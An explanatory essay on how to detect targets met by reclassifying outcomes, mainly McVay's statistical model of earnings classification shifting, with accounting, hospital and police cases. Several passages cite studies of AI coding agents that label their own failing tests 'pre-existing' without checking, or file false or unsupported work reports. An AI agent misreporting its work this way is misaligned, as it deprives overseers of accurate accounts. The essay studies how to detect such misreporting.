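# Detecting when agents meet targets by reclassifying outcomes instead of changing them

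## What reclassification is and why the total hides it

Reclassification means putting an outcome in a different category to meet a target, without changing the outcome. Companies can do it with expenses, hospitals with patients, police forces with crimes, and AI agents with the tests their code fails. Accounting is the easiest case to follow, because every item is an amount of money and the amounts have to add up.

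Suppose a company has sales of 100 and core expenses of 90, which are the recurring costs of running the business, such as materials, wages and marketing. Its core earnings are 10. The company also closed a plant this year at a cost of 2, which it reports as a special item, meaning a gain or charge it regards as unusual or infrequent. Ignoring tax, interest and depreciation, net income is 8. Investors expected core earnings of 12. The finance department now books 3 of the core expenses as part of the plant closure.

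| | Before | After moving 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Core expenses | 90 | 87 |
| Core earnings | 10 | 13 |
| Special items | 2 | 5 |
| Net income | 8 | 8 |

The company has beaten its target without selling more or spending less, and its bottom line is still correct. Accountants call this "classification shifting". *Earnings Management Using Classification Shifting* (McVay, 2006) describes it as a tool that research had largely ignored. The paper defines core expenses as two lines of the income statement, the cost of goods sold and the selling, general and administrative costs. It defines special items as those that are either unusual or infrequent, but not both.

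Targets leave out special items, such as the cost of closing a plant, because investors trying to predict next year's profit are more interested in costs that recur, such as wages. McVay notes that items closer to sales on the income statement tend to persist longer, and that analysts' forecasts usually exclude special items. A manager can therefore keep an unwelcome cost from counting against the target by recording it as a special item.

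### Four ways to meet a target

The company could have reached 13 by other routes. It could have improved the outcome, by finding a cheaper supplier and really spending 3 less. It could have moved the outcome in time, by pushing 3 of this year's expense into next year's books. Or it could have invented a result, by recording 3 of sales to a customer who does not exist. Suppose that next year's business would otherwise repeat this year's, and that nobody touches the figures again:

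| What the company does | Core earnings, this year and next | Net income, this year and next | What an investigator could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 3 less | 13, then 13 | 11, then 11 | Smaller payments to suppliers, and a saving that lasts |
| Moves 3 of expense into next year | 13, then 7 | 11, then 5 | Earnings ahead of cash, then behind it |
| Invents 3 of sales | 13, then 10 | 11, then 8 | No customer and no cash |
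| Reclassifies 3 of expense | 13, then 10 | 8, then 8 | Large special items, and core earnings that fall back |

Only in the last row does this year's net income stay at its true level of 8.

Moving an outcome in time works through accruals, the part of earnings not matched by cash received or paid in the same period. Most accruals are proper, such as a December sale that the customer pays for in February. But an expense pushed into next year is added to that year's own expenses, so core earnings drop to 7. McVay calls this a one-to-one cost. Classification shifting has no such "settling up". The 3 of ordinary expense recurs, the company classifies it properly this time, and core earnings fall from 13 to the 10 they would have been anyway. This fall is a reversal. A company that reports another special item next year may be able to delay the reversal by moving the expense again.

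The boundaries between the four are not always clear. A manager who cuts research spending to meet this year's earnings target has actually spent less, but McVay still counts that as earnings management because abandoning the projects may reduce the company's income later.

Invented outcomes fail a different check, which is whether the outcome exists. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount how staff at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to sell each customer more products, opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Asking the customers would reveal that they had not agreed to the accounts. The counterpart among AI agents is false success, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines as a claim of completion that the state of the system contradicts. More broadly, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing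 and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. A reclassified outcome would pass a check on whether it exists. The invoice is genuine and somebody paid it, but it is recorded on the wrong line.

### Four cases and what they share

McVay's leading example, which has the same form as the toy company's plant closure, is the food group Borden. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates company reporting, determined that Borden had put $192 million of marketing expense into a restructuring charge. When Borden restated its 1992 accounts, it moved $145.5 million from restructuring into operating expense, which did not change the year's net result. It also removed $119.3 million from the charge and added it back to 1992 income; about half of this was costs that belonged in 1993. The restatement therefore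 corrected errors in both classification and timing. It's hard to trace the $192 million through the restatement because it gives no separate figure for marketing.

The hospital case comes from England in the 2000s, where emergency departments had waiting-time targets. Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on research by Bevan and Hood, report that some hospitals reclassified stretchers as "beds" by putting them in hallways, which left patients on the same stretchers as before.

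A police force under pressure over burglary figures can record a break-in as trespass or criminal damage, the kind of downgrading that investigators looked for in Washington, D.C. Burglaries fall and the count of all recorded incidents does not move. (If the officer writes no report at all, the count does drop. That is concealment, and it leaves a different trace.)

For AI, the clearest example so far concerns coding agents, systems that write, run and test software with little supervision. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten of them build software features in successive stages, across 73 tasks. In 367 stages, the last test that the agent ran on its own work failed. In 321 of those, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before it started. It had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of the 321. Some of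 the unchecked labels may well have been right. But like the "restructuring" label on Borden's marketing bill, the "pre-existing" label leaves the failure in the log and stops it from counting against the work.

In all four cases, the target counts some outcomes and leaves others out. One of the excluded categories is flexible, meaning that the reporter (whoever assigns the labels) can influence its boundary. The reporter also has discretion over how to label individual outcomes, and an outsider judges performance from the labels without seeing the outcomes themselves.

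Reclassification stops being useful if any of these conditions is missing. McVay observes that classification shifting would be pointless if investors looked only at net income. The flexible category matters just as much. A restructuring charge is flexible because a manager can include normal severance pay in it, or more than its share of the legal bills. The charge for preparing computers for the year 2000 could have included the salaries of permanent technical staff. The documents supporting an expense may be too general for an auditor to tell which category it belongs in.

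Auditors may also miss reclassification. McVay suggests that they may spend less effort on classification because bottom-line income does not change. The usual warning sign, an abnormal jump in profit margins, may not appear either. Companies with special items tend to be doing badly, so even inflated core earnings are probably still lower than last year's.

Something similar happened at DXC, an information technology company formed by a merger in 2017. DXC published an adjusted net income figure that excluded costs related to mergers and separations. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023), it also wrongly excluded tens of millions of dollars of other costs. In one quarter, this inflated its adjusted net income of $573 million by at least $29 million. Each quarter, the controller's staff received a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of these cost lines and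 no project descriptions. An assistant controller repeatedly asked for support for the costs, did not get it, and noted that the gap "would not impact GAAP numbers", referring to the standard US accounting rules. That was correct, because the exclusions did not change DXC's official net income, but investors were relying on the adjusted figure.

### The same entry with different motives

The 3 that moved in the toy company may have been advertising that the finance director knew had nothing to do with the plant, which would be deliberate reclassification. It may have been the pay of managers who spent half the year winding the plant down and half on their usual work, in which case moving it would be an honest judgment at an unclear boundary. Or it may have been the demolition bill, which a clerk had entered under ordinary maintenance by mistake, and moving it would correct that error. All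 three cases produce the same income statement, with core earnings of 13, special items of 5 and net income of 8.

One of DXC's disputed items shows how unclear the boundary between categories can be. Over six quarters, the company booked more than $38 million of data center moving costs as merger integration. The move did combine sites from the two merged businesses, and the SEC called an employee who said so "technically correct". But before the merger, the landlord had told one of those businesses that it would not renew the lease, so the company would have had to move anyway. No one could have learned this from the spreadsheet. The SEC found negligence and "subjective determinations" by staff working without a written policy, and DXC settled without admitting or denying the findings.

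In *In the Matter of Archer-Daniels-Midland Company, Vince Macciocchi, and Ray Young* (2026), the SEC relied on executives' correspondence as evidence of intent. ADM, an agricultural company, had promised investors fast growth in its Nutrition segment. When Nutrition fell short, other segments gave it rebates on internal sales. This closely resembles reclassification, because although ADM changed internal prices rather than labels, as in the Borden case, it still moved profit from other segments to Nutrition. A $20.7 million rebate in 2021 raised Nutrition's growth from 17% to the 20% target. As that deal took shape, Macciocchi, who ran Nutrition, wrote to a colleague, "I don't like calling the white flake profit share a rebate" (white flake is a farm product that Nutrition bought from another segment), and the two settled on "risk sharing". The SEC found that Young, the finance chief who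 approved the same adjustment, was only negligent, so the same figures supported different findings about the two men. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Intent is harder to attribute to AI agents, but their labels can also lack supporting evidence. In a run reproduced in *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent reported that 13 tests failed without its change, all from network errors, and called the failures pre-existing. Agents in *FeatureArc* used the same label, but this agent had done the check needed to support it. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a checking tool flagged 11 pieces of another agent's code and the agent judged them acceptable, which could be a considered decision or an excuse. A label can also be right even if the agent didn't check it. Of the stages in *FeatureArc* that ended on a failing self-test, 45.2% still passed the hidden tests of the new behavior, not far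 below the 52.7% for stages that ended on a passing one. Many of the failures that agents dismissed may therefore have been unrelated to the feature.

Labels alone rarely establish intent, because a label records how an item was classified but not what the reporter knew at the time. The lease notice, the messages and the test on the starting code all came from outside the labels. Statistics can still help decide which labels to check against outside evidence.

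### The statistical vocabulary

A statistical test for reclassification starts from a benchmark, an estimate of what the result would be if nobody had reclassified anything. The residual is the unexpected part of the reported result, calculated by subtracting the benchmark. If the toy company's benchmark is core earnings of 10.5 and it reports 13, the residual is 2.5.

The benchmark usually comes from a regression, a formula fitted to many cases at once. The regression gives each known characteristic, such as last year's core earnings or sales growth, a weight called a coefficient, set so that the predictions come as close as possible overall to the reported results. A coefficient is how much the expected result changes when one characteristic rises by one unit and the others stay the same. The benchmark is only an estimate, and a company can also beat it without reclassifying anything, for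 example by finding a cheaper supplier.

Whether 2.5 is a lot depends on how widely honest companies scatter around their own benchmarks. The standard deviation measures that scatter and is roughly the typical size of a residual. Suppose the residuals follow the usual bell curve. If the standard deviation is 2, the toy company is 1.25 standard deviations above expectation, and about one honest company in ten would be at least that far above. If it is 1, the toy company is 2.5 standard deviations above, and fewer than one honest company in a hundred would be.

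Any cut-off therefore flags some honest reporters. The false positive rate is the share of honest reporters that a test wrongly flags. A rule that flags everyone more than two standard deviations above the benchmark has a rate of about 2.3%, or 23 of every thousand honest companies. The share of flags that are wrong can be much larger when most reporters are honest. Yang and colleagues built a detector for untrue claims in coding agents' reports. It flagged about 2% of the claims that human annotators had accepted, but about 9% of its flags were wrong. In one case, it wrongly flagged an agent's report that installing a software package had created a certain file. The file had been absent before, the installation succeeded, and installing that package normally creates the file. The detector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked that the file was there.

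## Estimating what the result should have been

The toy company's benchmark of 10.5 was an assumption, but an investigator has to estimate one from data. McVay modeled hers on an older benchmark for accruals. That benchmark cannot detect a cost that has only been moved from one line to another, but researchers have studied its faults for 35 years, and most of those faults can occur in any benchmark.

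### Accrual models

Accruals are a company's net income minus the cash from its operations, and an accrual model estimates how large they would normally be. *Accounting for uncertainty* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to choose a formula for normal accruals and estimate its coefficients from data. Accountants call the residual, the difference between actual and estimated accruals, "discretionary accruals". The name is too narrow, since the residual also contains honest estimation errors and the effects of anything the formula leaves out.

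The usual starting point is the formula in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations* (Jones, 1991). Such investigations decide whether domestic producers need protection from imports, which gives the producers a reason to look unprofitable. For one company in one year, the formula is:

normal accruals / A = a₁ × (1 / A) + a₂ × (ΔREV / A) + a₃ × (PPE / A)

A is the company's total assets a year earlier, ΔREV is the change in its revenue, and PPE is the original cost of its property, plant and equipment. Dividing by A makes companies of different sizes comparable. The 1/A term is a constant divided by A, and it allows for accruals that do not vary with revenue or equipment. The revenue term allows for the fact that a company that sells more usually has more unpaid customer bills and more stock, both of which raise accruals. The equipment term represents depreciation, the yearly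 charge for wear on past purchases. Depreciation lowers earnings without using cash, so a₃ is normally negative.

The weak point is revenue, because a manager can inflate it. If the toy company invents credit sales of 3, its revenue rises by 3, and so do its accruals, since no cash came in. With an a₂ of 0.1 (a made-up figure), the benchmark rises by 0.3, so only 2.7 of the fake sales appears in the residual. Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney (1995) examined a modified Jones model that replaces ΔREV with ΔREV − ΔREC, where ΔREC is the change in unpaid customer bills. The fake sales add 3 to both terms, so the benchmark doesn't change and the full 3 stays in the residual. However, a real increase in credit sales no longer raises the benchmark either, so it looks more suspicious than before.

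### How often accrual models are right

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested five benchmarks: the Jones model, the modified Jones model, and three simpler ones that used a company's average past accruals, its accruals from the previous year, or the median for its industry. They tested each benchmark on 1,000 randomly chosen firm-years (one company's results for one year), on companies with extreme performance, on firm-years to which they had added a known amount of manipulation, and on SEC enforcement cases.

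*Earnings management*, a chapter in a research textbook, repeats the random and planted parts with fresh data. With nothing planted, a test that should have flagged 5% of firm-years as too high flagged 7.8% under the Jones model and 8.2% under the modified one. The chapter suggests this may be because the test ignored the added uncertainty of predicting a year outside the fit. Each formula was fitted to a company's other years and then used to predict the test year, so the test treated ordinary prediction error as a warning sign. Dechow and colleagues had corrected for this.

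Power, the chance of detecting manipulation when it exists, was poor. It was generally well under 50% when the planted amount was below 10% of a company's assets, and real manipulation can be far smaller than 10%. In 1993, the contact lens division of Bausch and Lomb shipped large quantities to distributors less than two weeks before the year ended, and some of its staff gave distributors unauthorized rights to return the lenses. The SEC found that this inflated the company's net income by at least $17.6 million, or 11%. That misstatement is serious for an investor, but it was only about 0.7% of the company's assets of roughly $2.5 billion.

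Dechow and colleagues concluded that all of their models flagged companies with extreme performance too often. To address this, *Performance Matched Discretionary Accrual Measures* recommends comparing each suspect company with one that performed about as well.

Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026), in *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms*, trace the problem to the Jones model leaving out typical profitability. Competition keeps most companies' true profitability within a fairly narrow range, so an investigator has some idea of a company's likely earnings before opening its accounts. The Jones model in effect estimates true earnings as cash flow plus the accruals that its formula predicts. Fiechter and Wallmeier instead take a weighted average of typical profitability, this adjusted cash flow and the company's reported earnings, and give the most weight to whichever is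 most precise. Using 149,219 US firm-years between 1987 and 2022, they estimated the weights at 0.064 for typical profitability, 0.731 for adjusted cash flow and 0.206 for reported earnings.

For a company with assets of 100, an adjusted cash flow of 5 and reported earnings of 10, the modified Jones model gives true earnings of 5 and a residual of 5. Typical profitability in the sample, which includes many loss-making companies, was −1.4% of assets, so the weighted average gives true earnings of about 5.6 and a residual of 4.4.

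The adjustment seems small, and it matters less than the accompanying explanation of why successful companies appear to have manipulated their earnings. Reported earnings are true earnings plus some error, honest or not. An investigator who selects companies with high reported earnings will therefore include many whose errors happened to be positive, and those errors end up in the residual. To measure the effect, Fiechter and Wallmeier drew 1,000 groups of 100 firm-years and tested whether each group's average residual differed from zero. They used the modified Jones model and two common variants, which also control for cash flow or profitability.

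| Benchmark | Random companies, nothing planted | Random companies, 2% of assets planted | Above-median earners, nothing planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Jones | 5.7% flagged | 60.0% detected | 90.8% flagged |
| With cash flow | 5.7% flagged | 59.8% detected | 99.4% flagged |
| With profitability | 5.0% flagged | 46.0% detected | 6.7% flagged |

Among firms with above-median earnings, two of the three benchmarks almost always flagged manipulation where none had been planted. Controlling for profitability fixed this but missed more real manipulation in random groups. Fiechter and Wallmeier conclude that the best version depends on how the investigator chose the suspects. They recommend the cash flow version for a random group and the profitability version for a group chosen on reported earnings. For a group chosen on their own estimate of true earnings, the plain modified Jones model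 should work best in theory, but the cash flow version did better in the real data.

A wrong choice can appear to work well. In tests on groups of 100 companies with high estimated true earnings, the profitability version detected planted understatements of profit in every trial, but it also reported a significant result in 99.9% of the trials with nothing planted.

Accounting researchers have not settled on one version of the model. Fiechter and Wallmeier cite a count of 93 studies published in leading journals between 2016 and 2020, of which 42 added a control for profitability, 26 added one for cash flow, and 26 used the modified Jones model with neither. *Accruals and long-term nonfinancial assets and liabilities* (2025) argues against controlling for the current year's profitability because accruals are a large part of earnings, so the two necessarily move together. That is true, but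 when a group is chosen on reported earnings, this link creates the false signal, and I see no way to remove that signal without such a control.

Other false signals come from ordinary business facts that the formula leaves out. *The effects of firm growth*, by Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh, points out that fast-growing companies need more stock and more customer credit, so benchmarks that don't properly control for growth flag too many of them. The formula is also out of date. *Accruals and long-term nonfinancial assets and liabilities* shows that average accruals at US companies fell from about −4% to −8% of assets between 1988 and 2019, while the kinds that Jones set out to explain stayed near −4%. The rest come from items such as write-downs of goodwill, the premium a company pays when it buys another. For a company with a lot of goodwill, the old formula sets normal accruals too high,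 which can hide manipulation. Adding other long-term assets and liabilities to the formula, and allowing for larger write-offs in bad times, improved its detection of planted amounts between 2% and 20% of assets.

Inflated earnings are also easier to detect in larger groups, because averaging over many companies cancels much of the variation that manipulation didn't cause. With groups of 10 instead of 100, the modified Jones model detected Fiechter and Wallmeier's planted 2% in only 15.8% of trials. A benchmark can therefore reveal that a group has inflated its earnings without identifying which members did it.

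### Why accrual models miss a relabeled cost

When the toy company moved 3 of core expenses into its plant closure, net income stayed at 8. If operations brought in 6 of cash, accruals were 2 both before and after the move. Revenue and equipment did not change, so neither did the Jones benchmark, and the residual is the same however much the company moved.

An accrual model might have detected part of Borden's restructuring charge, because some of those costs belonged in the following year. It would not have detected the marketing costs that Borden relabeled as restructuring. To detect those, the benchmark has to predict core earnings, because that is the figure the relabeling changes.

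### McVay's model of core earnings

Comparing companies that report large special items with those that don't would give the wrong answer. In McVay's data, companies whose special items came to at least 5% of sales had average core earnings of −14% of sales, against 9.5% for the rest. If some companies with large special items also moved ordinary costs into them, their poor results would hide the resulting increase in core earnings.

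McVay therefore estimated what each company's core earnings should have been, given its circumstances:

CEₜ = β₀ + β₁CEₜ₋₁ + β₂ATOₜ + β₃ACCₜ₋₁ + β₄ACCₜ + β₅ΔSALESₜ + β₆NEGₜ + εₜ

The subscript t marks this year and t−1 last year. CE is core earnings divided by sales. McVay divides by sales rather than assets because the assets of companies with special items may be misstated. She leaves depreciation out of core earnings because writing down a machine automatically reduces its later depreciation. The residual, εₜ, is unexpected core earnings.

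Last year's core earnings contribute most of the prediction, since profitable companies tend to stay profitable: the correlation between one year's core earnings and the next year's is 0.80. ATO, or asset turnover, is sales divided by the average net assets used in operations. A discount grocer sells a lot from few assets at a thin margin and a jeweler does the reverse, so higher turnover usually goes with lower core earnings. McVay also included turnover because a company with a large special item may be changing its strategy, and with it the balance between margin and turnover.

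ACC is accruals divided by sales. The formula includes last year's accruals because earnings from accruals persist less than earnings received as cash. It includes this year's accruals because they indicate unusually good or bad performance, although McVay acknowledges that they may also bias the model, since part of them can come from the special item itself.

ΔSALES is the percentage change in sales. Sales growth raises the margin by spreading fixed costs such as rent over more sales. NEG equals ΔSALES when sales fall and zero otherwise, so falling sales have a separate slope. Companies cut costs more slowly when business shrinks than they add them when it grows, so a fall in sales lowers the margin more than an equal rise raises it.

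### A worked residual

We can work through the calculation for an invented company using the median coefficients from McVay's regressions. Last year its core earnings were 10% of sales and its accruals −5%. This year its turnover is 2, its accruals are −10% of sales, and its sales have fallen by 5%.

| Term | Median coefficient | This company | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.03 | | 0.0300 |
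| Last year's core earnings | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.0740 |
| Asset turnover | −0.002 | 2 | −0.0040 |
| Last year's accruals | −0.18 | −0.05 | 0.0090 |
| This year's accruals | 0.18 | −0.10 | −0.0180 |
| Change in sales | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.0025 |
| Extra slope for falling sales | 0.21 | −0.05 | −0.0105 |
| Expected core earnings | | | 0.0780 |

If the company reports 0.095, its residual is 0.095 − 0.078 = 0.017, or 1.7 cents of unexpected profit on each dollar of sales. The reported figure is still lower than last year's 0.10.

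Combining these medians is only illustrative. Each is taken across a set of regressions, so there may be no industry and year with this combination. A real test would use the coefficients for the company's own industry and year.

A residual of 0.017 would not be enough to accuse anyone either, since the middle half of the residuals in McVay's sample lay between −0.033 and 0.044. The standard deviation was 0.148, and in a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the middle half would lie between about −0.10 and 0.10. Most companies are much closer to their benchmarks than that and a few are extremely far away, so an investigator who wants a particular false positive rate should take the cut-off from the actual residuals instead of a normal distribution.

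### The model of the change

To look for a reversal in the following year, McVay needed a second benchmark, for how much core earnings would normally change:

ΔCEₜ = φ₀ + φ₁CEₜ₋₁ + φ₂ΔCEₜ₋₁ + φ₃ΔATOₜ + φ₄ACCₜ₋₁ + φ₅ACCₜ + φ₆ΔSALESₜ + φ₇NEGₜ + νₜ

ΔCE is the change in core earnings from the year before, ΔATO is the change in turnover, and νₜ is the unexpected change. The formula includes the previous level of core earnings and their previous change because unusual results tend to move back toward normal, and very unusual ones move back faster. This matters a great deal for companies in trouble, whose core earnings rose by an average of 3.6% of sales in the year after a large special item, while other companies' fell slightly. A simple check for falling profits would miss a company that recovered less than expected.

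The median coefficients, in the order of the formula, are 0.02, −0.16, −0.07, 0.003, −0.15, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.20. Suppose the invented company's sales and turnover hold steady next year and its accruals return to −5% of sales. The formula predicts that core earnings will rise by about 0.011, from the reported 0.095 to 0.106. If the company then reports 0.089, core earnings have fallen by 0.006 and the unexpected change is about −0.017.

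### Fitting the models to comparable companies

McVay grouped 76,901 firm-years by industry and year, then ran a separate regression for each group with at least 15 companies, for a total of 599 regressions per model. A recession or a jump in oil prices then affects the benchmark as well as the company. The coefficients can also differ between industries, which helps because a fall in sales may hurt an airline more than a wholesaler.

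McVay predicted each company's core earnings using coefficients estimated without that company. Otherwise, the company's own inflated figure would raise the benchmark and shrink the residual. This would hardly matter in the sample's largest industry, which has 851 companies, but in an industry with 15, one unusual company can greatly change the seven coefficients in the formula for the level of core earnings.

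Adjusted R-squared measures how much of the variation in results a formula explains, with a penalty for each characteristic it uses. The median was about 78% for the level of core earnings and 52% for the change. The fit for the level ranged from 58% in aircraft to 94% in wholesale, so a residual of the same size is more informative in some industries than in others. Some terms contributed little. Asset turnover was statistically significant in only 36% of the regressions for the level, probably because it differs more between industries than within them.

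An R-squared of 78% is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of it reflects large, lasting differences between companies. The amounts an investigator is looking for have to show up in the remaining 22%, along with all the unexpected results that have innocent causes.

### What a benchmark needs in any field

The cases behind a benchmark have to be comparable in whatever affects the honest result. Formulas that ignored growth wrongly flagged growing companies, and a benchmark could wrongly flag a coding agent for the same reason. An agent that works on old, neglected software will encounter more failures that existed before it started than one that works on clean code. A benchmark that pools the two will flag the first agent for correctly reporting those failures as pre-existing.

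The benchmark should also use inputs that the reporter cannot relabel. Most inputs to McVay's formula meet this requirement, because moving a cost from core expenses to special items leaves this year's sales, turnover and accruals unchanged. The exception is last year's core earnings. If a company moved costs worth 0.02 of sales last year, its benchmark this year is too high by 0.74 × 0.02, or about 0.015. If it moves the same amount again, only about 0.005 appears in the residual. A police force's burglary benchmark would have a similar flaw if it relied on last year's recorded burglaries. Emergency calls from the public would be harder for officers to reclassify.

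Finally, the data used to fit the benchmark must not be full of reclassified results. If every company in an industry moved costs equal to 2% of sales into special items, the inflated margin would look normal and no company would stand out, even if the tested company were left out of the fit. McVay's sample has some protection because only 31% of the firm-years included a special item that reduced income, and the rest had no such charge in which to hide a cost. Fiechter and Wallmeier checked their own estimates by removing 941 firm-years linked to SEC enforcement actions, and the results barely changed, but this check covers only manipulation that the SEC caught. Where a target has applied to everyone for years, as waiting-time targets did in English emergency departments, an investigator may have to fit the benchmark to records from before the target existed.

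## Testing whether unexpected success comes from the flexible category

A high residual can come from a real saving, a gap in the formula or relabeled costs. McVay ran four tests to tell these apart, each aimed at an explanation the previous test left open.

### Larger special items, larger residuals

If companies hide ordinary costs in special items, those with larger special items should beat their benchmarks by more. McVay fitted a straight line to the residuals from all 76,901 firm-years:

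unexpected core earnings = α₀ + α₁ × (special items / sales) + error

The slope, α₁, was 0.022, so each extra dollar of special items was associated with 2.2 cents of unexpected core earnings. McVay infers that about 2.2% of special items were really core expenses, since a company that hides 2.2 cents of core expenses in each dollar of special items raises its core earnings by that amount.

Average special items were about $13.1 million, so 2.2% comes to $287,000 per firm-year, or roughly half a cent per share. In the 8,043 firm-years with special items of at least 5% of sales, the estimate is $1.66 million, or almost three cents per share, which is enough to turn a narrow miss into a success.

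The slope is an average, so it doesn't show how many companies moved costs. Every company might have moved 2.2 cents of ordinary costs into each dollar of its charge. Or, if all the charges were the same size, one company in 45 might have filled its whole charge with ordinary costs while the others moved nothing.

Chance is unlikely to explain the result. The t-statistic, the estimate divided by the typical size of its chance error, was 4.61, and values above about 2 seldom arise by luck. But the result depends heavily on the benchmark. The slope is positive only when the benchmark allows for the poor performance of companies with large special items, and it turned negative when McVay left accruals out of the formula.

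Even if the benchmark is right, core earnings may beat it because the event behind the special item improved the business. A company that closes a losing plant reports a large charge and may start saving money the same year. Its core earnings would then beat the benchmark even if it had relabeled nothing.

### Whether the gain lasts

McVay's answer was to look at the following year. Suppose again that the toy company's business would otherwise repeat itself, with core earnings of 10 and special items of 2 each year:

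| What the company does | Core earnings in years 1, 2 and 3 | Special items in years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a lasting saving of 3 | 13, 13, 13 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Moves 3 of cost in year 1 only | 13, 10, 10 | 5, 2, 2 |
| Moves 3 of cost every year | 13, 13, 13 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Cuts advertising by 3 in year 1 only | 13, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 2 |

When a company relabels a cost as a special item for only one year, the gain in core earnings reverses the next year, unlike the gain from a lasting saving. So if relabeling explains the residuals, companies with larger special items this year should have a worse change in core earnings next year than the benchmark for that change predicts.

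They did, with a slope of −0.010 and a t-statistic of −2.24. Less than half of the original 2.2 cents reversed. McVay gives two reasons why the reversal might be incomplete. A company might include $100 of this year's ordinary costs and $25 of next year's in its special item, so next year's core expenses would rise by only $75. Or it might report another special item and move the same costs again. Kodak, for example, reported "nonrecurring" losses in 10 of 12 years.

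About 16% of the companies in the sample had special items two years in a row, so McVay estimated the reversal separately for them. The slope was −0.026 for companies with no new special item the following year, a reversal slightly larger than the original gain. The reversal was too small to distinguish from zero for companies that did have a new one. This fits the idea that companies need a new special item to keep the costs hidden.

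It also shows the main weakness of the reversal test, which can't distinguish a company that moves 3 every year from one that found a lasting saving, because both have the same core earnings. The first test may miss it too, since last year's inflated core earnings raise the benchmark. Only the special items, at 5 every year, look odd. McVay regards her estimate as a lower bound because her method detects only temporary shifting.

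The test also depends on the hidden cost recurring. DXC's data center moving costs, for example, would end with the move, so they could not lower core earnings later.

McVay's averages are also less clear-cut than the slopes. Companies with special items of at least 5% of sales beat the benchmark for the following year's predicted change by an average of 0.4% of sales. Results within this group got worse as special items got larger, but the fitted line drops below zero only when special items exceed about 40% of sales, or about 13% for companies with no new special item the next year. Perhaps restructuring brought real improvements to most of these companies, and returning costs cancelled them only where the charges were largest. But the companies with very large charges may also have been the ones still in trouble.

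A temporary spending cut is harder to rule out. In the table, a company that skips a year's advertising has the same core earnings as one that moves the bill into special items. The toy company's special items would reveal the difference, but real companies often cut budgets in the same bad years in which they report special items. McVay found the pattern at all levels of performance, whereas budget cuts should have produced it only among the worst performers. The pattern also remained after she accounted for changes in research spending.

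Nagar and Sen (2016), in *Classification Shifting*, built a benchmark that accounts for managers' decisions about discretionary spending and inventory. They still found shifting between 1990 and 2010, but concluded that McVay's model seems to overstate its size. Abdalla and Clubb (2024), in *Classification shifting using income-decreasing special items*, revised the model again and found that their estimates of shifted costs predicted later earnings the way actual shifted costs should. Temporary cuts therefore probably explain some, but not all, of McVay's result.

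Share prices offer weaker support. If investors had taken the inflated core earnings at face value, they should have been disappointed when the costs returned. McVay found that shares in companies with both high unexpected core earnings and large special items returned about 9.6% less than other companies' shares over the next year, after controlling for several known influences. The t-statistic was only 1.80, and the result was no longer statistically significant when she included companies that analysts did not follow.

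### Items that cannot hide ordinary costs

Ordinary costs are easier to misclassify as some kinds of special item than others. *Detecting Opportunistic Special Items* (Cain, Kolev and McVay, 2018) describes the chipmaker International Rectifier, which had to restate special items from 2003 to 2007 as operating expenses. The restated items included severance pay unrelated to any announced layoff plan and the cost of starting up production at certain facilities. A goodwill write-off, by contrast, contains no payroll or invoices, so it offers little room for such costs.

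If relabeling causes the pattern, it should appear for restructuring charges and be absent for goodwill write-offs. The database for McVay's main tests combines all special items into one figure, so she read the annual reports and earnings announcements for 190 firm-years between 1996 and 2000, all from S&P 500 companies with special items of at least 5% of sales. She classified losses on selling assets and write-offs of goodwill, property and equipment as "not shiftable". She classified everything else as "shiftable", including any charge that mixed the two kinds without separating them.

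| | Unexpected core earnings this year, per dollar of special items | Unexpected change next year |
|---|---|---|
| Shiftable items | +26.8 cents | −13.2 cents |
| Items that are not shiftable | +2.4 cents (not significant) | +18.1 cents |

The 2.4-cent estimate has a margin of error of about 14 cents either way, so those items may still have contained some ordinary costs. But even the top of that range, about 16 cents, is well below 26.8 cents. The next year, companies with larger shiftable items lost about half of their unexpected gain, while those with larger write-offs and losses on sales did better than predicted. McVay considers the better-than-predicted results consistent with real improvement.

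Taken literally, the 26.8 cents means that more than a quarter of these companies' shiftable charges were ordinary costs. That figure may not apply to companies in general, because it comes from a small sample of large companies with large charges. The half of the gain that didn't reverse could reflect lasting savings or costs that the companies moved again.

Epidemiologists call this kind of comparison a negative control. They look for the effect where the suspected cause cannot produce it, and if it appears there anyway, something else is responsible. According to *Negative controls and how to use them*, the control must be subject to the same hidden influences as the case under investigation. McVay's control only partly meets that condition. A company that writes off a factory and one that lays off staff may both be in trouble, so a benchmark that mishandles poor performance should affect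 both. But layoffs can cut costs immediately, while a goodwill write-off is only a bookkeeping entry, so the comparison can't rule out quick savings from a restructuring. The reversal is still needed for that. *Negative controls* also points out that a result near zero can come from two biases that cancel each other.

The choice of control items also depends on the target. Cain and colleagues report that the paper-goods maker Kimberly-Clark restated part of an asset write-off as ordinary depreciation for 1995 to 1999. An equipment write-off can therefore hide depreciation. This doesn't spoil McVay's test, because her core earnings exclude depreciation, but it would spoil the same test on a profit target that includes depreciation.

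This test is less reliable than the table suggests. In Nagar and Sen's data, McVay's model did not detect shifting through shiftable items, although their own model did.

### Companies that just met the target

We should expect managers to relabel more when doing so lets them meet a target they would otherwise miss. McVay used analysts' forecasts as the target and estimated a separate slope for firm-years in which earnings equaled the forecast or beat it by one cent.

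Each dollar of special items was associated with 4.2 cents of unexpected core earnings at companies that just met the forecast, compared with 1.5 cents at other companies. This 2.7-cent difference between the slopes is called an interaction. The reversal the next year was also 2.9 cents per dollar larger at companies that just met the forecast.

The interaction is more informative than a direct comparison of the two groups. Companies that just met their forecasts beat the benchmark by an extra 1.7% of sales even with no special items, but that could be because companies having a good year tend to meet their forecasts. That tendency would not explain why their residuals rose faster with special items.

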